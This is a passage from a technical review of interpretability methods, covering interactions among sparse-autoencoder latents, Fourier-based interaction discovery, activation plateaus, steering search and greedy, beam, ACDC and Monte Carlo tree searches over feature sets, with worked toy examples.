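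For each prompt, Ma and colleagues took the 16 most active latents at one layer and one token position. They left everything else in the activation unchanged, including the SAE's reconstruction error. They tried 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets of these latents, chosen at random, and used 256 to fit the additive model and 128 to test it. The main experiments covered six tasks, including subject–verb agreement, IOI and factual recall, in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

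At the main layers studied, which were fairly late in each model, the additive model left little unexplained. The median SAR₁ was between 1.5 and 8.2 per cent across the 18 combinations of model and task. At the earliest layers tested, it was between 11 and 32 per cent. This may be because an earlier change passes through more nonlinear layers before it reaches the output. The trend didn't hold for a copying task in Llama-3.1 8B, where SAR₁ was 20 per cent at layer 8 and 26 per cent at layer 27.

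Latents also interact less than arbitrary directions do. Ma and colleagues split the same part of the activation into 16 randomly rotated directions, keeping their total the same. The latents had a lower median SAR₁ in all 18 combinations. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median was 2 per cent for latents and 12 per cent for the random directions, but for IOI in Gemma-3 4B the difference was negligible.

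The remaining interactions rarely changed which subset looked best. Among the 128 test subsets, the additive model's top choice fell short of the true best by an average of 2.7 per cent of the range between the best and worst values. Adding a term for each pair of latents reduced this shortfall to 0.5 per cent and raised the rank correlation between predicted and measured values from 0.978 to 0.996.

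These results suggest that additive scores can work well for active latents in later layers, but they don't show that a gradient would give the right scores. Ma and colleagues fitted their additive model to hundreds of interventions, whereas a gradient describes the response near one state.

The experiments also covered only the strongest latents at a single position, so they left out latents that become active after an ablation. SAR₁ tended to rise with the number of latents. On a number-comparison task in Gemma-3 1B, it rose from 4.6 per cent with six latents to 8.7 per cent with twenty. Latents in a circuit of several hundred across many layers might interact much more.

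A steering experiment gives this concern some support. Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 latent directions, each at a different layer of Llama-3.1 8B, and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. An additive model left 64 per cent of the variance unexplained, and adding terms for pairs of directions reduced this to 39 per cent. However, steering at many layers may not be the only reason for the 64 per cent figure. Accuracy changes only when the model's top answer changes, so it responds less smoothly than the logit gaps used in most other experiments.

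Adding pairs can also make predictions worse. On the law questions alone, the unexplained share rose from 77 to 93 per cent. The model with pairs has to estimate 137 numbers instead of 17 from only 100 questions per subject, so it probably fitted some noise.

### Finding interactions from random subsets

Researchers can find interactions without testing each pair separately by removing many features at once, then working out which combinations explain the results. Each run provides evidence about many pairs and larger sets. Kang, Butler and colleagues developed this approach in *SPEX* (2025), mainly for the words in a prompt, which they remove by replacing them with a mask. The same mathematics applies to attention heads or latents.

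The method rewrites v(S) as a sum with one term for every possible set of features T:

v(S) = Σ_T (−1)^{|S∩T|} w(T)

This is a Fourier transform for functions of on/off variables. The coefficient w(T) measures how much the result depends on the features in T jointly, on average over what else is present. For a pair, it is a quarter of the average second difference. The five-feature example has 32 coefficients, but only eight aren't zero:

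- **No features:** 1.3, the average value over all sets.
- **Single features:** −0.25 for each of a, b, c and d, and −0.3 for e.
- **Pairs:** −0.25 for a and b, and +0.25 for c and d.

The single coefficients are negative because the sign factor is −1 when the feature is present. The squared coefficients, excluding the average, add up to the variance of v(S). The two pairs account for 27 per cent of this variance, the same share that the additive model couldn't explain.

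With n features there are 2ⁿ coefficients, too many to estimate without further assumptions. *SPEX* assumes that most coefficients are close to zero (the function is sparse) and that the large ones involve only a few features. An algorithm can then recover the large coefficients from far fewer than 2ⁿ runs. With 100 features, this takes about 20,000 runs for interactions of up to five features.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number of runs by adding an assumption of hierarchy: if a large set has an important interaction, some of its smaller subsets do too. Their method works as follows:

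1. Choose random sets of features, keeping each feature with a probability of one half. Run the model with each set and record the result.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to these results. This is a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees exactly, which requires no more runs of the language model, and keep the largest.
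4. Optionally, estimate the kept coefficients again by fitting them directly to the recorded results.

Decision trees suit hierarchical interactions because they divide the data by one feature at a time. In the five-feature example, a tree might first split on c, because random sets with c have a higher average value than those without it. C has this average effect because half of the random sets contain d. The tree can then split the sets with c on d, so that the two splits together represent the interaction. A search that builds up from an empty set has more trouble finding this pair, because c adds nothing on its own.

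Once the method has found the coefficients, a standard optimisation program can find the set with the highest predicted value without running the language model again. With the eight coefficients above, it would correctly choose c, d and either a or b as the best set of three.

Butler and colleagues used between 2n·log₂n and 8n·log₂n runs for n features, or about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 features. In tests on film reviews and image captions, ProxySPEX predicted the results as well as SPEX with about a tenth as many runs. Fitting the trees also takes time, so ProxySPEX was only about three times as fast on reviews and five times as fast on captions.

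For 100 features, the larger budget would also be enough to test every pair once. But testing pairs in the full model measures each interaction in only one context and misses cases such as the three-way redundancy above. Testing random sets of features covers many contexts and can reveal interactions among three or more features.

### What the interactions add

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with LASSO, which fits an additive model and sets small values to zero. They used film reviews, two kinds of question answering, and image captions. On sets that neither method had seen, ProxySPEX's R² was on average 15 to 25 per cent higher. ProxySPEX kept improving with more runs while LASSO levelled off, as we would expect if interactions explained the remaining variation. SPEX often did worse than LASSO with the same number of runs because it had too little data.

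They also tested parts of a model instead of words. Using 96 attention heads from three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they measured the model's accuracy on 120 history questions for 5,000 random sets of heads, which took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. They then used ProxySPEX and LASSO to choose which heads to keep, and tested the choices on the remaining 111 questions. They did this for early, middle and late layers, varying the number of heads kept.

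The heads chosen by ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than those chosen by LASSO in every case. They also did better than the best of 5,000 random sets of the same size. This is direct evidence that accounting for interactions can lead to better sets, but the test had 111 questions, so a single answer changes accuracy by almost a percentage point.

Butler and colleagues also report that interactions between heads in the same layer become stronger in later layers. Some of this increase may come from the ablation procedure. After removing heads, they scaled up the combined output of the layer's remaining heads to compensate. Removing one head therefore changes the strength of the others in its layer, which creates an interaction even if the model has none.

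### When the assumptions fail

The evidence for hierarchy comes from words and image patches. Butler and colleagues looked at the largest interactions for 20 examples in each of two tasks. For every interaction, they removed one feature at a time and checked whether the smaller set was also among the largest interactions. On average, more than 80 per cent of the smaller sets were. We don't know whether this also holds for SAE latents.

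Some functions have no such hierarchy. An example is the toy circuit described earlier, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its three parts are 1. If all three parts start at 1 and ablation sets them to 0, removing a part changes the output from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1, depending on how many others remain. These changes average out to zero, so the coefficients for single parts are zero. Those for pairs are too, which leaves only the coefficient for all three together. A decision tree algorithm has no basis for choosing the right first split, because no single feature helps predict the output.

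Butler and colleagues confirmed this problem in a simulation. They created functions from ten random sets of five features, with no smaller interactions, and found that boosted trees predicted them poorly. If sparsity fails instead, the method needs more runs, because the number needed grows with the number of important interactions.

A researcher can detect many such failures by testing the fitted trees on new random sets. If the predictions are poor, the interactions taken from the trees may not describe the model. But good predictions don't rule out a rare interaction. Suppose an effect requires ten features together. A random set contains all ten only once in 1,024 times on average, so 5,000 runs would include about five examples. Trees that missed the effect would have almost the same average error. The same is true for ten redundant features, because a random set leaves out all ten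 just as rarely.

Random sets are also much larger than most circuits. They keep about half of the features, while a useful circuit may keep 1 per cent, so the fitted model has to extrapolate. Smaller random sets would be closer to the circuit, but they would contain all of the jointly necessary features even less often.

The number of features is also an obstacle. For the roughly 10,700 latents that changed between two prompts in the smallest Gemma examples, the same formula gives between 290,000 and 1.1 million runs. A researcher would first have to cut the list to a few hundred latents, and the obvious way is to use gradient scores. But filtering by scores from the intact model can remove the backups that the search is meant to find. Recalculating the scores after removing the highest-scoring latents might keep some of those backups on the list. This worked for attention heads when the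 researchers already knew which heads to remove, but it has not been tested for latents.

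## Thresholds, plateaus and other non-smooth responses

A model can respond abruptly in several ways, which cause different problems. Search may seem the natural choice for all of them, because a gradient describes the response to a very small change.

A kink is a point where the slope changes suddenly but the output doesn't jump. ReLU, max(0, x), has one at zero, where the slope goes from 0 to 1. The gradient on either side is correct for that side, and integrated gradients (IG) attributions still add up to the total change in output.

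At a jump, the output itself changes suddenly. JumpReLU encoders, which the Gemma SAEs use, jump at their threshold, and TopK encoders jump at their cutoff. A metric that counts correct answers also jumps, because an answer changes only when another token overtakes the leading one.

A plateau is a region where changing the input has little effect on the output. Past the plateau's boundary, the output changes quickly. Even if the function is smooth, its slope on the plateau gives little information about where that boundary is.

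Gradients can vary so fast from one input to the next that the gradient at any single input is close to noise. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi et al., 2017) found that in plain deep networks before training, the correlation between gradients at different inputs falls exponentially with depth. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, make the decline much slower. Transformers have skip connections, so this is probably a smaller problem for language models.

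### A jump that the slopes miss

Take a latent that outputs its input x when x is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If x rises from 0 to 1, the output also rises from 0 to 1. The slope is 0 on the first half of the path and 1 on the second, so IG gives a score of 0.5. The other 0.5 is the jump at the threshold:

total change = integral of the slope + jump = 0.5 + 0.5

Completeness therefore fails by exactly the size of the jump. Adding more steps doesn't close the gap, which helps to distinguish a gap caused by a jump from one caused by using too few steps. But the size of the gap doesn't show how to divide the jump among several features that together pushed the input over the threshold.

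Replacing the jump with a steep ramp restores completeness in theory, but in practice a very steep boundary can cause as much trouble as a jump. If the ramp is 0.01 wide, its slope is about 50. A sum with ten evenly spaced steps will usually miss the ramp and still give about 0.5. If a step lands on the ramp, that step contributes about 5 instead of the correct 0.5.

An encoder's threshold matters only if the path being scored goes through the encoder. When Marks and colleagues scored latents, they changed the activations directly, so the threshold did not affect the scores. The threshold does matter when a researcher scores one latent's effect on another in a later layer, because the later latent's encoder lies between them.

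### A Hessian that misses both interactions

Kinks cause a different problem for second-order corrections, which use the curvature at one point. In the five-feature example,

F = min(1, a + b) + max(0, c + d − 1) + 0.6e

the first term stays at 1 when all features are near 1, and the second equals c + d − 1. Near the all-on point, F is therefore just c + d + 0.6e. This function has no curvature, so every entry of the Hessian is zero. Yet a and b have an interaction of −1, and c and d have an interaction of +1.

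| Pair removed | Gradient prediction | With second-order correction | True change in F |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| c, d | −2 | −2 | −1 |

Zhang and Wang's warning ratio also fails here. It is zero for c and d, which suggests a reliable score, but the predicted change is twice the true change.

The function a + b − ab + cd + 0.6e equals F in all 32 on/off states, but its Hessian contains the two interactions, −1 and +1, so the second-order correction predicts both joint removals exactly. Whether the correction works therefore depends on how the function behaves between the on and off states, which ablation never tests.

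Recomputing the slope at several points along the way improves the predictions for F. With five steps, they become −0.8 for a and b and −1.2 for c and d. But the researcher still has to choose which pair to move.

The Hessian of a real language model is rarely exactly zero, because most models use smooth activation functions and attention also adds curvature. An MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token position separately, comes close to the toy case if it uses ReLU. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) note in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* that the slopes of a ReLU MLP stay constant as long as the same neurons are active.

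### Plateaus in language models

In *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested how GPT-2 small responds to growing perturbations. They rotated the residual stream vector at an early layer in random directions without changing its length. The model's output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They found no such plateau when they started from a random vector instead of a real activation.

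Part of the flat start comes from their metric, KL divergence, whose slope is always zero at zero perturbation. But they used the same metric for the random vectors, so it can't explain why the random vectors gave different results.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually blended one real activation into another. In one example, they used the final token's activations after the first layer for "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" replacing "very". The output stayed close to the first prompt's output, changed sharply around the middle of the blend, then stayed close to the second's. For prompts with similar endings, such as "mist" and "dust", the output changed almost linearly.

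Untrained models also responded almost linearly, and the boundaries were sharper in larger models and after more training. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several model families, but not in Gemma, which was used in many of the SAE experiments discussed earlier.

A plateau seems to come from many small nonlinear effects that build up over the layers, and its boundary is not a single kink. As a blend crossed one boundary, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer of a Qwen model changed sign. Shinkle and Heimersheim found that in GPT-2 Large the plateaus become flatter and the boundaries sharper with each layer. Holding the MLP outputs constant eliminated the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. The slopes of the MLPs also rose sharply at the boundary.

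### Whether features have special directions

If a model corrects small errors but responds to its own features, smaller perturbations should be enough to affect its output along feature directions than along other directions. As evidence for this, Heimersheim and Mendel reported that a smaller move changed the output when an activation was moved towards another real activation than when it was moved towards a random one.

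Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in the comparison. Moving from x towards y means adding y − x, which also removes part of x, and that removal has a large effect by itself. They therefore added the difference between two other real activations instead. This had almost the same effect as adding the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Heimersheim has since noted in the original report that he is less confident in its result.

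Lee and Heimersheim also added the directions of inactive SAE latents to the activations. These changed the output more than completely random directions did, but they changed it more than the matched random directions only for some SAEs. Most of these comparisons use averages over about two million tokens. Averaging can hide plateaus, because if each prompt has a sharp boundary at a different distance, the average rises gradually.

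Slopes still carry information about directions. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) reports that from layer 3 of GPT-2 onwards, the slope of the loss is significantly larger along differences between real activations than along random directions, even those with matched covariance.

More recent evidence comes from mixtures of directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated early activations towards two candidate features, such as wealth and gender, and towards mixtures of the two. They recorded the angle at which the change in a late layer passed a set threshold, then summarised the results for each pair with an exponent p. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture must be

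2^(1/2 − 1/p)

times as large as a perturbation in one direction to leave the plateau. With p = 2 the factor is 1, so neither direction is special. If each direction had its own independent threshold, p would be infinite and the factor would be 1.41.

In Gemma-2-9B, p averaged 2.42 for directions built from contrasting prompts and 2.28 for the most active SAE latents, while the random controls were close to 2. The mixtures therefore need to be only about 6 and 4 per cent larger. The result for contrasting prompts held in six models, so it is probably real, but p is much closer to the value expected with no special treatment than to the value expected with independent thresholds. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim expect imperfect directions to lower p, so true features might have a larger effect. They also acknowledge that plateaus could reflect general robustness to unusual activations rather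 than correction for particular features.

### How far an intervention has to go

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly the output of a block of layers changed at each angle around a circle through two activations, in several models with about 8 billion parameters. Two real activations usually had a barrier between them, where the output changed quickly, but synthetic activations with similar statistics usually did not.

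They argue that steering works by moving an activation across such a barrier. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving one token's activation into the refusal region was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. They also steered a model from English to Chinese, choosing the strength separately for each case so that the activation landed in the Chinese region. Compared with a fixed strength, this reduced the number of non-Chinese tokens by 19 per cent and increased the number of Chinese tokens by 4 per cent. The same change can evidently cross a boundary in one case and fall short in another, and the gradient at the starting activation doesn't show which will happen.

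Plateaus distort scores less when the change being scored is small. Lee and Heimersheim found that short perturbations changed a late layer of GPT-2 in proportion to their length. This is consistent with how well gradients have worked for single latents, which usually move the residual stream only a little. Replacing a whole residual stream vector or removing hundreds of latents is much more likely to cross a boundary.

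Keeping only a few latents may also take the model away from its plateaus. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* that activations assembled from SAE latents lacked the plateaus of real activations. A circuit test creates similar artificial activations when it replaces most latents with zeros or averages. Slopes from the intact model may therefore be a poor guide to how the model responds during the test.

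### Searching for a steering setting

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how hard it is to search responses like these. They steered three models towards 20 concepts, such as humour, hedging and evil, by adding one direction to the residual stream. They searched over the layer and strength.

The steered model answered 100 questions at each setting. A second model, Gemma 3 12B, rated each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it expressed the concept and again for how coherent it was. The setting's score is the average of the two ratings over all answers.

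Many neighbouring settings worked well for some concepts, but for others a small change of layer or strength from a good setting lowered the score steeply. Concepts whose direction varied more from question to question tended to need more trials and to reach lower scores, though both correlations were moderate (0.44 and −0.46).

Robertson and colleagues used an optimiser that chooses each new setting based on earlier scores. Each run had 50 trials to search across all layers and nine strengths. Gemma 3 27B has 567 such combinations, so a run tests fewer than a tenth of them. On average, runs took 13.7 trials to reach 95 per cent of the best score they found. Reaching that level quickly doesn't mean the best score was good, because a run that finds only poor settings can do the same.

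They then limited the search to 15 layers. They compared the model's activations on prompts that did and didn't call for the concept, and kept the layers where the differences pointed most consistently in the same direction. This reduced the average number of trials from 13.7 to 8.2 and hardly changed the average final score. But it noticeably lowered the score for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by as much as 10.8 points.

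Even in this small search, fifty trials require 5,000 answers, which take more than three hours to generate with Gemma 3 27B on one high-end graphics processor. The search involves only two choices, whereas a search over sets of latents involves choosing whether to keep each latent.

### Scores without a usable gradient

Accuracy has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so its gradient gives every feature a score of zero. Researchers usually take the gradient of the logit gap instead, but this can rank features differently from their effect on accuracy. Suppose one feature adds 3 to the gap on a prompt where the gap is 5, and another adds 0.2 on a prompt where the gap is 0.1. The first has the larger effect on the average gap, but only removing the second makes an answer wrong. Search can use accuracy directly, although it also gets no information from a removal that leaves every answer unchanged.

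Whole generated answers cause a similar problem. The model chooses one token at a time, and each choice affects all later ones. A small change to a feature changes the probabilities smoothly, but each chosen token either stays the same or switches to another. A sampled answer therefore has no gradient with respect to the feature.

Gradient methods get around this by scoring a fixed answer. The researcher feeds the answer to the model and takes the gradient of the answer's log probability, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing did with their aligned and misaligned answers. The result depends on whether the chosen answers are typical, because a feature may make misaligned answers more likely in general without making the chosen one more likely.

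Scoring features by their effect on the log probability of a fixed answer can also give too much weight to style. Suppose a style feature adds 0.02 to the log probability of every token in a 200-token answer, for a total of 4. Another feature adds 1 to the log probability of the opening word, which determines whether the model complies or refuses. The style feature scores four times as high, but the other feature has far more influence on the kind of answer the model generates.

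Search can instead generate new answers after every intervention and rate them with any method, including a human reader or another model. The result then depends on the quality of the ratings. When Robertson and colleagues had three models judge the same steered answers, all three agreed on the best setting for only 9 of the 20 concepts. Their highest scores for each concept were close, however, so the choice of judge affected the chosen setting more than the estimate of how well steering works.

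Sampling doesn't rule out gradients completely, because the average score over all possible answers is a smooth function even though each answer is not. If p(y) is the probability of answer y, r(y) is its score, and f is a feature's activation, then

average score = Σ_y p(y)·r(y)

∂(average score)/∂f = Σ_y p(y)·r(y)·∂log p(y)/∂f

To estimate this slope, a researcher can sample answers, rate them, and average the gradients of their log probabilities, each multiplied by the answer's rating. This method is called REINFORCE in reinforcement learning. It works with any rating and gives slopes for all features from the same answers. But the estimates can be very noisy, and they describe only small changes to the features.

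### When a rough response favours search

An abrupt response is a good reason to test full-sized changes rather than rely on slopes, but this doesn't always require searching over sets of features. Suppose a metric is 1 when ten particular features out of 100 are all active, and 0 otherwise. With a hard threshold, every slope in the full model may be zero, but removing the features one at a time identifies all ten in 100 runs.

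A search that starts with no features has much more trouble with the same metric. Adding features one at a time has no effect until all ten are present. There are about 17 trillion possible sets of ten, and the wrong ones give no guidance towards the right one.

Search methods use the results of earlier trials to decide what to try next, which works only if similar sets of features tend to have similar values. If the response is so rough that they don't, search has little advantage over random guessing, and gradients can fail too.

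Averaging can also make gradients useful again. In the five-feature example, a has a slope of zero when all the features are on. The sum a + b is 2 at that point. If a researcher adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to this sum and averages the slope over many samples, the sum falls below the cap of 1 about 16 per cent of the time, so the average slope of a is 0.16. Removing b raises that average to 0.50, which shows that the two features are redundant. The same procedure gives c an average slope of 0.84 with d present and 0.50 with d removed.

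Averaging over a path works similarly if enough steps land near the boundary. Averaging also helps with shattered gradients, since the average of 100 independent readings has a tenth of the noise of a single reading. But noisy activations, like the points on a path, may never occur on real text.

Averaging gradients doesn't capture a hard jump, because the gradients on either side leave out the jump no matter how many the researcher averages. Averaging the outputs instead does capture it, but then the researcher has to compare the results of full-sized changes, as in ablation or search.

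## Searching over sets of features: greedy, beam and tree search

There are usually far too many sets of features to measure the kept-set value v(S) of every one, so a search measures some sets and uses the results to decide which to measure next. Greedy search follows a single sequence of sets, beam search follows several sequences at once, and tree search can return to an earlier choice and try a different one.

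### Forward selection

Forward selection is a greedy search that builds a set from nothing:

1. Start with every feature ablated.
2. Add each remaining feature to the current set in turn and measure v.
3. Keep the addition that gives the highest value.
4. Repeat until the set is large enough or no addition raises the value.

The five-feature example is F = min(1, a + b) + max(0, c + d − 1) + 0.6e. On their own, a and b each give 1, e gives 0.6, and c and d give 0. Suppose the search breaks the tie by taking a. The best addition is then e, which raises the value to 1.6. After that, b adds nothing because the first term is already at its maximum of 1, and c and d each add nothing without the other. The search stops at 1.6, although a, c and d together would give 2.0.

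If the search has to take a third feature anyway, it can only choose at random. If it picks c, the next round will find d and reach the full value of 2.6 with four features, but if it picks b, the next round will find no feature that improves the value.

One remedy is to consider adding features in pairs. With a in the set, adding c and d together gains 1, which is more than adding e with any other feature would gain. But testing every pair is impractical with thousands of features. Another remedy is to try swaps once the set is full. From a, c and e, replacing e with d raises the value from 1.6 to 2.0. From a, b and e, no single swap raises the value, so the search would first have to make a swap that leaves it unchanged.

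### When greedy selection has a guarantee

Forward selection can't do too badly if v has two properties. The first is that v is monotone, meaning that adding a feature never lowers it. The second is that v is submodular, meaning that a feature never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. If S is part of T, and i is in neither, then

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)

Let S* be the best set of k features and S_t the greedy set after t steps. Measure values from the all-ablated state, so that v(∅) = 0. Then

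v(S*) ≤ v(S_t ∪ S*) ≤ v(S_t) + Σ_{i∈S*} [v(S_t ∪ {i}) − v(S_t)] ≤ v(S_t) + k·[v(S_{t+1}) − v(S_t)]

The first inequality holds because v is monotone, the second because it is submodular, and the third because the greedy step takes the largest available gain. Each step therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best set. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of its original size, which is below 37 per cent. So forward selection reaches at least 63 per cent of the best value.

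This guarantee can hold when features are redundant. In the example, b adds 1 to the empty set and nothing once a is present, which is consistent with submodularity. The guarantee no longer applies when features are jointly necessary, because c adds nothing to the empty set but adds 1 to a set that contains d. Forward selection still gets 1.6 out of 2.0 here, but only because the second term is small. If that term counted ten times as much, the search would still stop at 1.6, while the best set of three would be worth 11.

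Language models also break monotonicity, since adding some attention heads lowers the logit gap between the right and wrong answers. So the guarantee probably doesn't apply to most circuits. Greedy selection can still work well where features hardly interact, as Ma and colleagues found for the strongest latents in later layers. If v is exactly additive, forward selection finds the best set of every size.

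The reverse is true when the aim is to break the output with as few removals as possible. Greedy search then finds jointly necessary features immediately but has difficulty finding redundant ones.

Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates*, use such removals to test classifiers for tabular data. They rank groups of columns by how much removing each one weakens the prediction, then remove the groups in that order until the answer changes. They don't assume submodularity, so they don't claim to find the smallest possible number of groups, but they report that their method stays close to more thorough searches. Because they rank the groups only once, two redundant groups would both rank near the bottom. Measuring again after each removal would show when the second one becomes important.

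### Backward elimination

Backward elimination starts with every feature present. In each round, it tries removing each remaining feature and makes the removal that costs the least.

In the example, removing either a or b doesn't lower the value, so suppose the search removes a. Removing b, c or d would now lower the value by 1, so the search removes e, which lowers it by only 0.6. This leaves b, c and d, with a value of 2.0, the highest possible for three features. The search finds this set because it starts with both c and d present, so it can measure the full effect of each, and because it measures b again after removing a.

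If the search continues to two features, removing any one of b, c and d leaves a value of 1.0, while e with either a or b would give 1.6. The search can't choose either of those pairs because it has already discarded e. Each set it produces is a subset of the previous one, so, like a ranking, it can't find both the best three features and the best two here.

Backward elimination can also fail to remove features that cancel each other out, because it removes only one at a time. In the toy circuit of Hadad and colleagues, it will keep both irrelevant parts.

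### ACDC

ACDC is a form of backward elimination designed for circuits. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed it to automate a procedure that researchers had been carrying out by hand. It removes edges and works like this:

1. Choose a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each one, and a threshold τ.
2. Go through the components in order, from the output back to the input.
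3. For each component, test the incoming edges one at a time by giving the edge its activation from the corrupted prompt and running the model.
4. If the KL divergence from the full model's output rises by less than τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.

ACDC tests each edge with all the previously removed edges still corrupted. If a component loses all its outgoing edges, it no longer affects the output, so ACDC removes its incoming edges too. Unlike attribution patching, ACDC can use KL divergence, because it makes full-sized changes.

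Ordinary backward elimination tests every remaining edge before each removal, whereas ACDC tests each edge only once. This saves a great deal of computation, but the result can depend on the order of the tests. In the five-feature example, ACDC would remove whichever of a and b it tested first and keep the other. Conmy and colleagues tested later layers before earlier ones, and found one case where the order changed the results.

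The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total damage. Suppose we apply ACDC's rule to the five features, using the drop in v instead of the rise in KL divergence. A threshold of up to 0.6 leaves four features, and one between 0.6 and 1 leaves three, with the best value of 2.0. A threshold just above 1 allows every removal and leaves no features, so no threshold leaves two.

On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the edges covered all five types of component in their circuit. Conmy and colleagues also compared ACDC with two other methods on five tasks with known circuits. One learns which components to keep, and the other ranks attention heads by a gradient score. ACDC separated circuit edges from other edges better than both methods on three of the five tasks.

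This is some evidence that search works better than gradient attribution, although edge attribution patching did better than ACDC on most tasks in the later comparison by Syed and colleagues.

The replacement values can also matter more than the search. Two of the five tasks used tiny transformers that implement a known program. ACDC did poorly on both when it replaced activations with corrupted ones, but recovered the circuits perfectly, at any threshold, when it replaced them with zeros.

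ACDC also tends to miss heads that work against the right answer. If the search uses the logit gap, removing such a head raises the score, so the search always removes it. KL divergence penalises changes in either direction, but ACDC still kept these heads only when the threshold was very small.

### Beam search

Greedy search keeps only one set after each round, so it can't recover from an early mistake. Beam search keeps w sets, where w is the beam width. In each round, it extends every set by each possible feature, measures the resulting sets and keeps the best w.

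With a width of two, the search starts with a and b, which have the highest values alone. In the second round it keeps the pairs {a, e} and {b, e}, both worth 1.6. No third feature improves either pair, so the search ends there. The second place in the beam is wasted because a and b are interchangeable.

A width of three leaves room for one more pair. Five pairs tie for this place with a value of 1.0: {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}. Whether the search succeeds depends on how it breaks this tie. The last four pairs each contain one of the two jointly necessary features, so adding the other in the third round gives 2.0. If the search keeps {a, b} instead, it ends at 1.6.

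The table compares the searches. The last column shows how many distinct sets each search measures to reach three features, excluding the all-on and all-off states.

| Search | Value with two features | Value with three features | Sets measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward selection | 1.6 | 1.6 | 12 |
| Backward elimination | 1.0 | 2.0 | 9 |
| Beam of two | 1.6 | 1.6 | 17 |
| Beam of three | 1.6 | 2.0 in four of five tie-breaks | 21 |
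| Every set of three | – | 2.0 | 10 |

With only five features, measuring every set of three is easier than using a beam. But choosing ten features out of 100 with a beam of five means measuring fewer than 5,000 sets instead of trillions. It may also help to run both forward selection and backward elimination and take the better result at each size, since in the table they fail at different sizes.

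A wider beam helps only if the useful partial sets score well enough to stay in it. When an effect requires many features together, these partial sets stay in the beam only by chance.

### How often beam search misses the best answer

Researchers can't measure how often beam search fails without knowing the true best answer, which they usually can't find. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, found it for a related problem. They used logical formulas, such as "(cat or car) and white", to describe where in an image a neuron in a vision model is active. A formula's score is the area where the formula and the neuron overlap, divided by the total area that either covers. Earlier researchers had used beam search to build such formulas one concept at a time.

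La Rosa and Gilpin calculate upper and lower limits on the score each partial formula could reach. If one formula's upper limit is below another's lower limit, they can discard the first formula and every formula that extends it. This guarantees that they find the best formula without scoring all of them.

They compared the results with those of beam search with a width of five, on images whose labelled concepts often overlap. Beam search missed the best formula for 9 per cent of neurons in ResNet, 23 per cent in AlexNet and 39 per cent in DenseNet. The failures often involved "and" or "and not", where the value of a concept depends on what it is combined with. For one neuron, beam search found "(table or sink) and white", which scores 0.036, while "(white and table) or sink" scores 0.040. Both formulas use the same concepts, but beam search can't revise the order in which it combined them.

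Beam search often missed the exact best formula but usually came close to its score. For the ResNet neurons where the beam search formula differed from the best one, the average score was 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the best formula. In 17 per cent of these cases, the two formulas had the same score and differed only in form.

The guarantee would be hard to extend to circuits. La Rosa and Gilpin calculate their limits from stored labels and activations, without running the vision model again. In the hardest setting, they estimated limits for about 100 million partial formulas per neuron but calculated exact scores for only 47. For a language model, no limit on v(S) is as quick to calculate, because the features can interact in any way that the later layers allow.

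### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) records every partial set it has tried and can return to any of them. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021) traces the method to 2006, when it raised programs for the board game Go from average amateur to advanced play. MCTS later became a central part of AlphaGo.

For sets of features, each node of the tree is a set s, and each branch adds one feature i. The search repeats four steps:

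1. **Selection.** Starting from the empty set, move down the tree by adding the feature with the highest value of Q(s, i) + C·√(ln N(s) / N(s, i)).
2. **Expansion.** On reaching a set with untried additions, add one of them and record the new set in the tree.
3. **Rollout.** Add random features until the set has the required size, then measure v.
4. **Backup.** Add the result to the averages of all the branches on the path, and update their counts.

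Q(s, i) is the average result of the runs that added i to s. N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s, i) is the number of those visits that added i. The first term favours features that have done well, and the second favours features the search has rarely tried. The constant C sets the balance between them.

Suppose the search has visited the empty set 20 times. It added c in six of these runs, with an average result of 1.63, and a in two runs, with an average of 1.47. With C = 1, the formula gives 2.34 for c and 2.69 for a, so the search adds a next, which gives more information about a. With C = 0.1, the formula gives 1.70 for c and 1.59 for a, so the search adds c instead.

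Rollouts help with jointly necessary features because they score a feature by the complete sets it leads to. For each feature, the table shows the average value of all three-feature sets that contain it, which random rollouts estimate.

| First feature | Value alone | Average value in sets of three |
|---|---|---|
| a or b | 1.0 | 1.47 |
| c or d | 0 | 1.63 |
| e | 0.6 | 1.60 |

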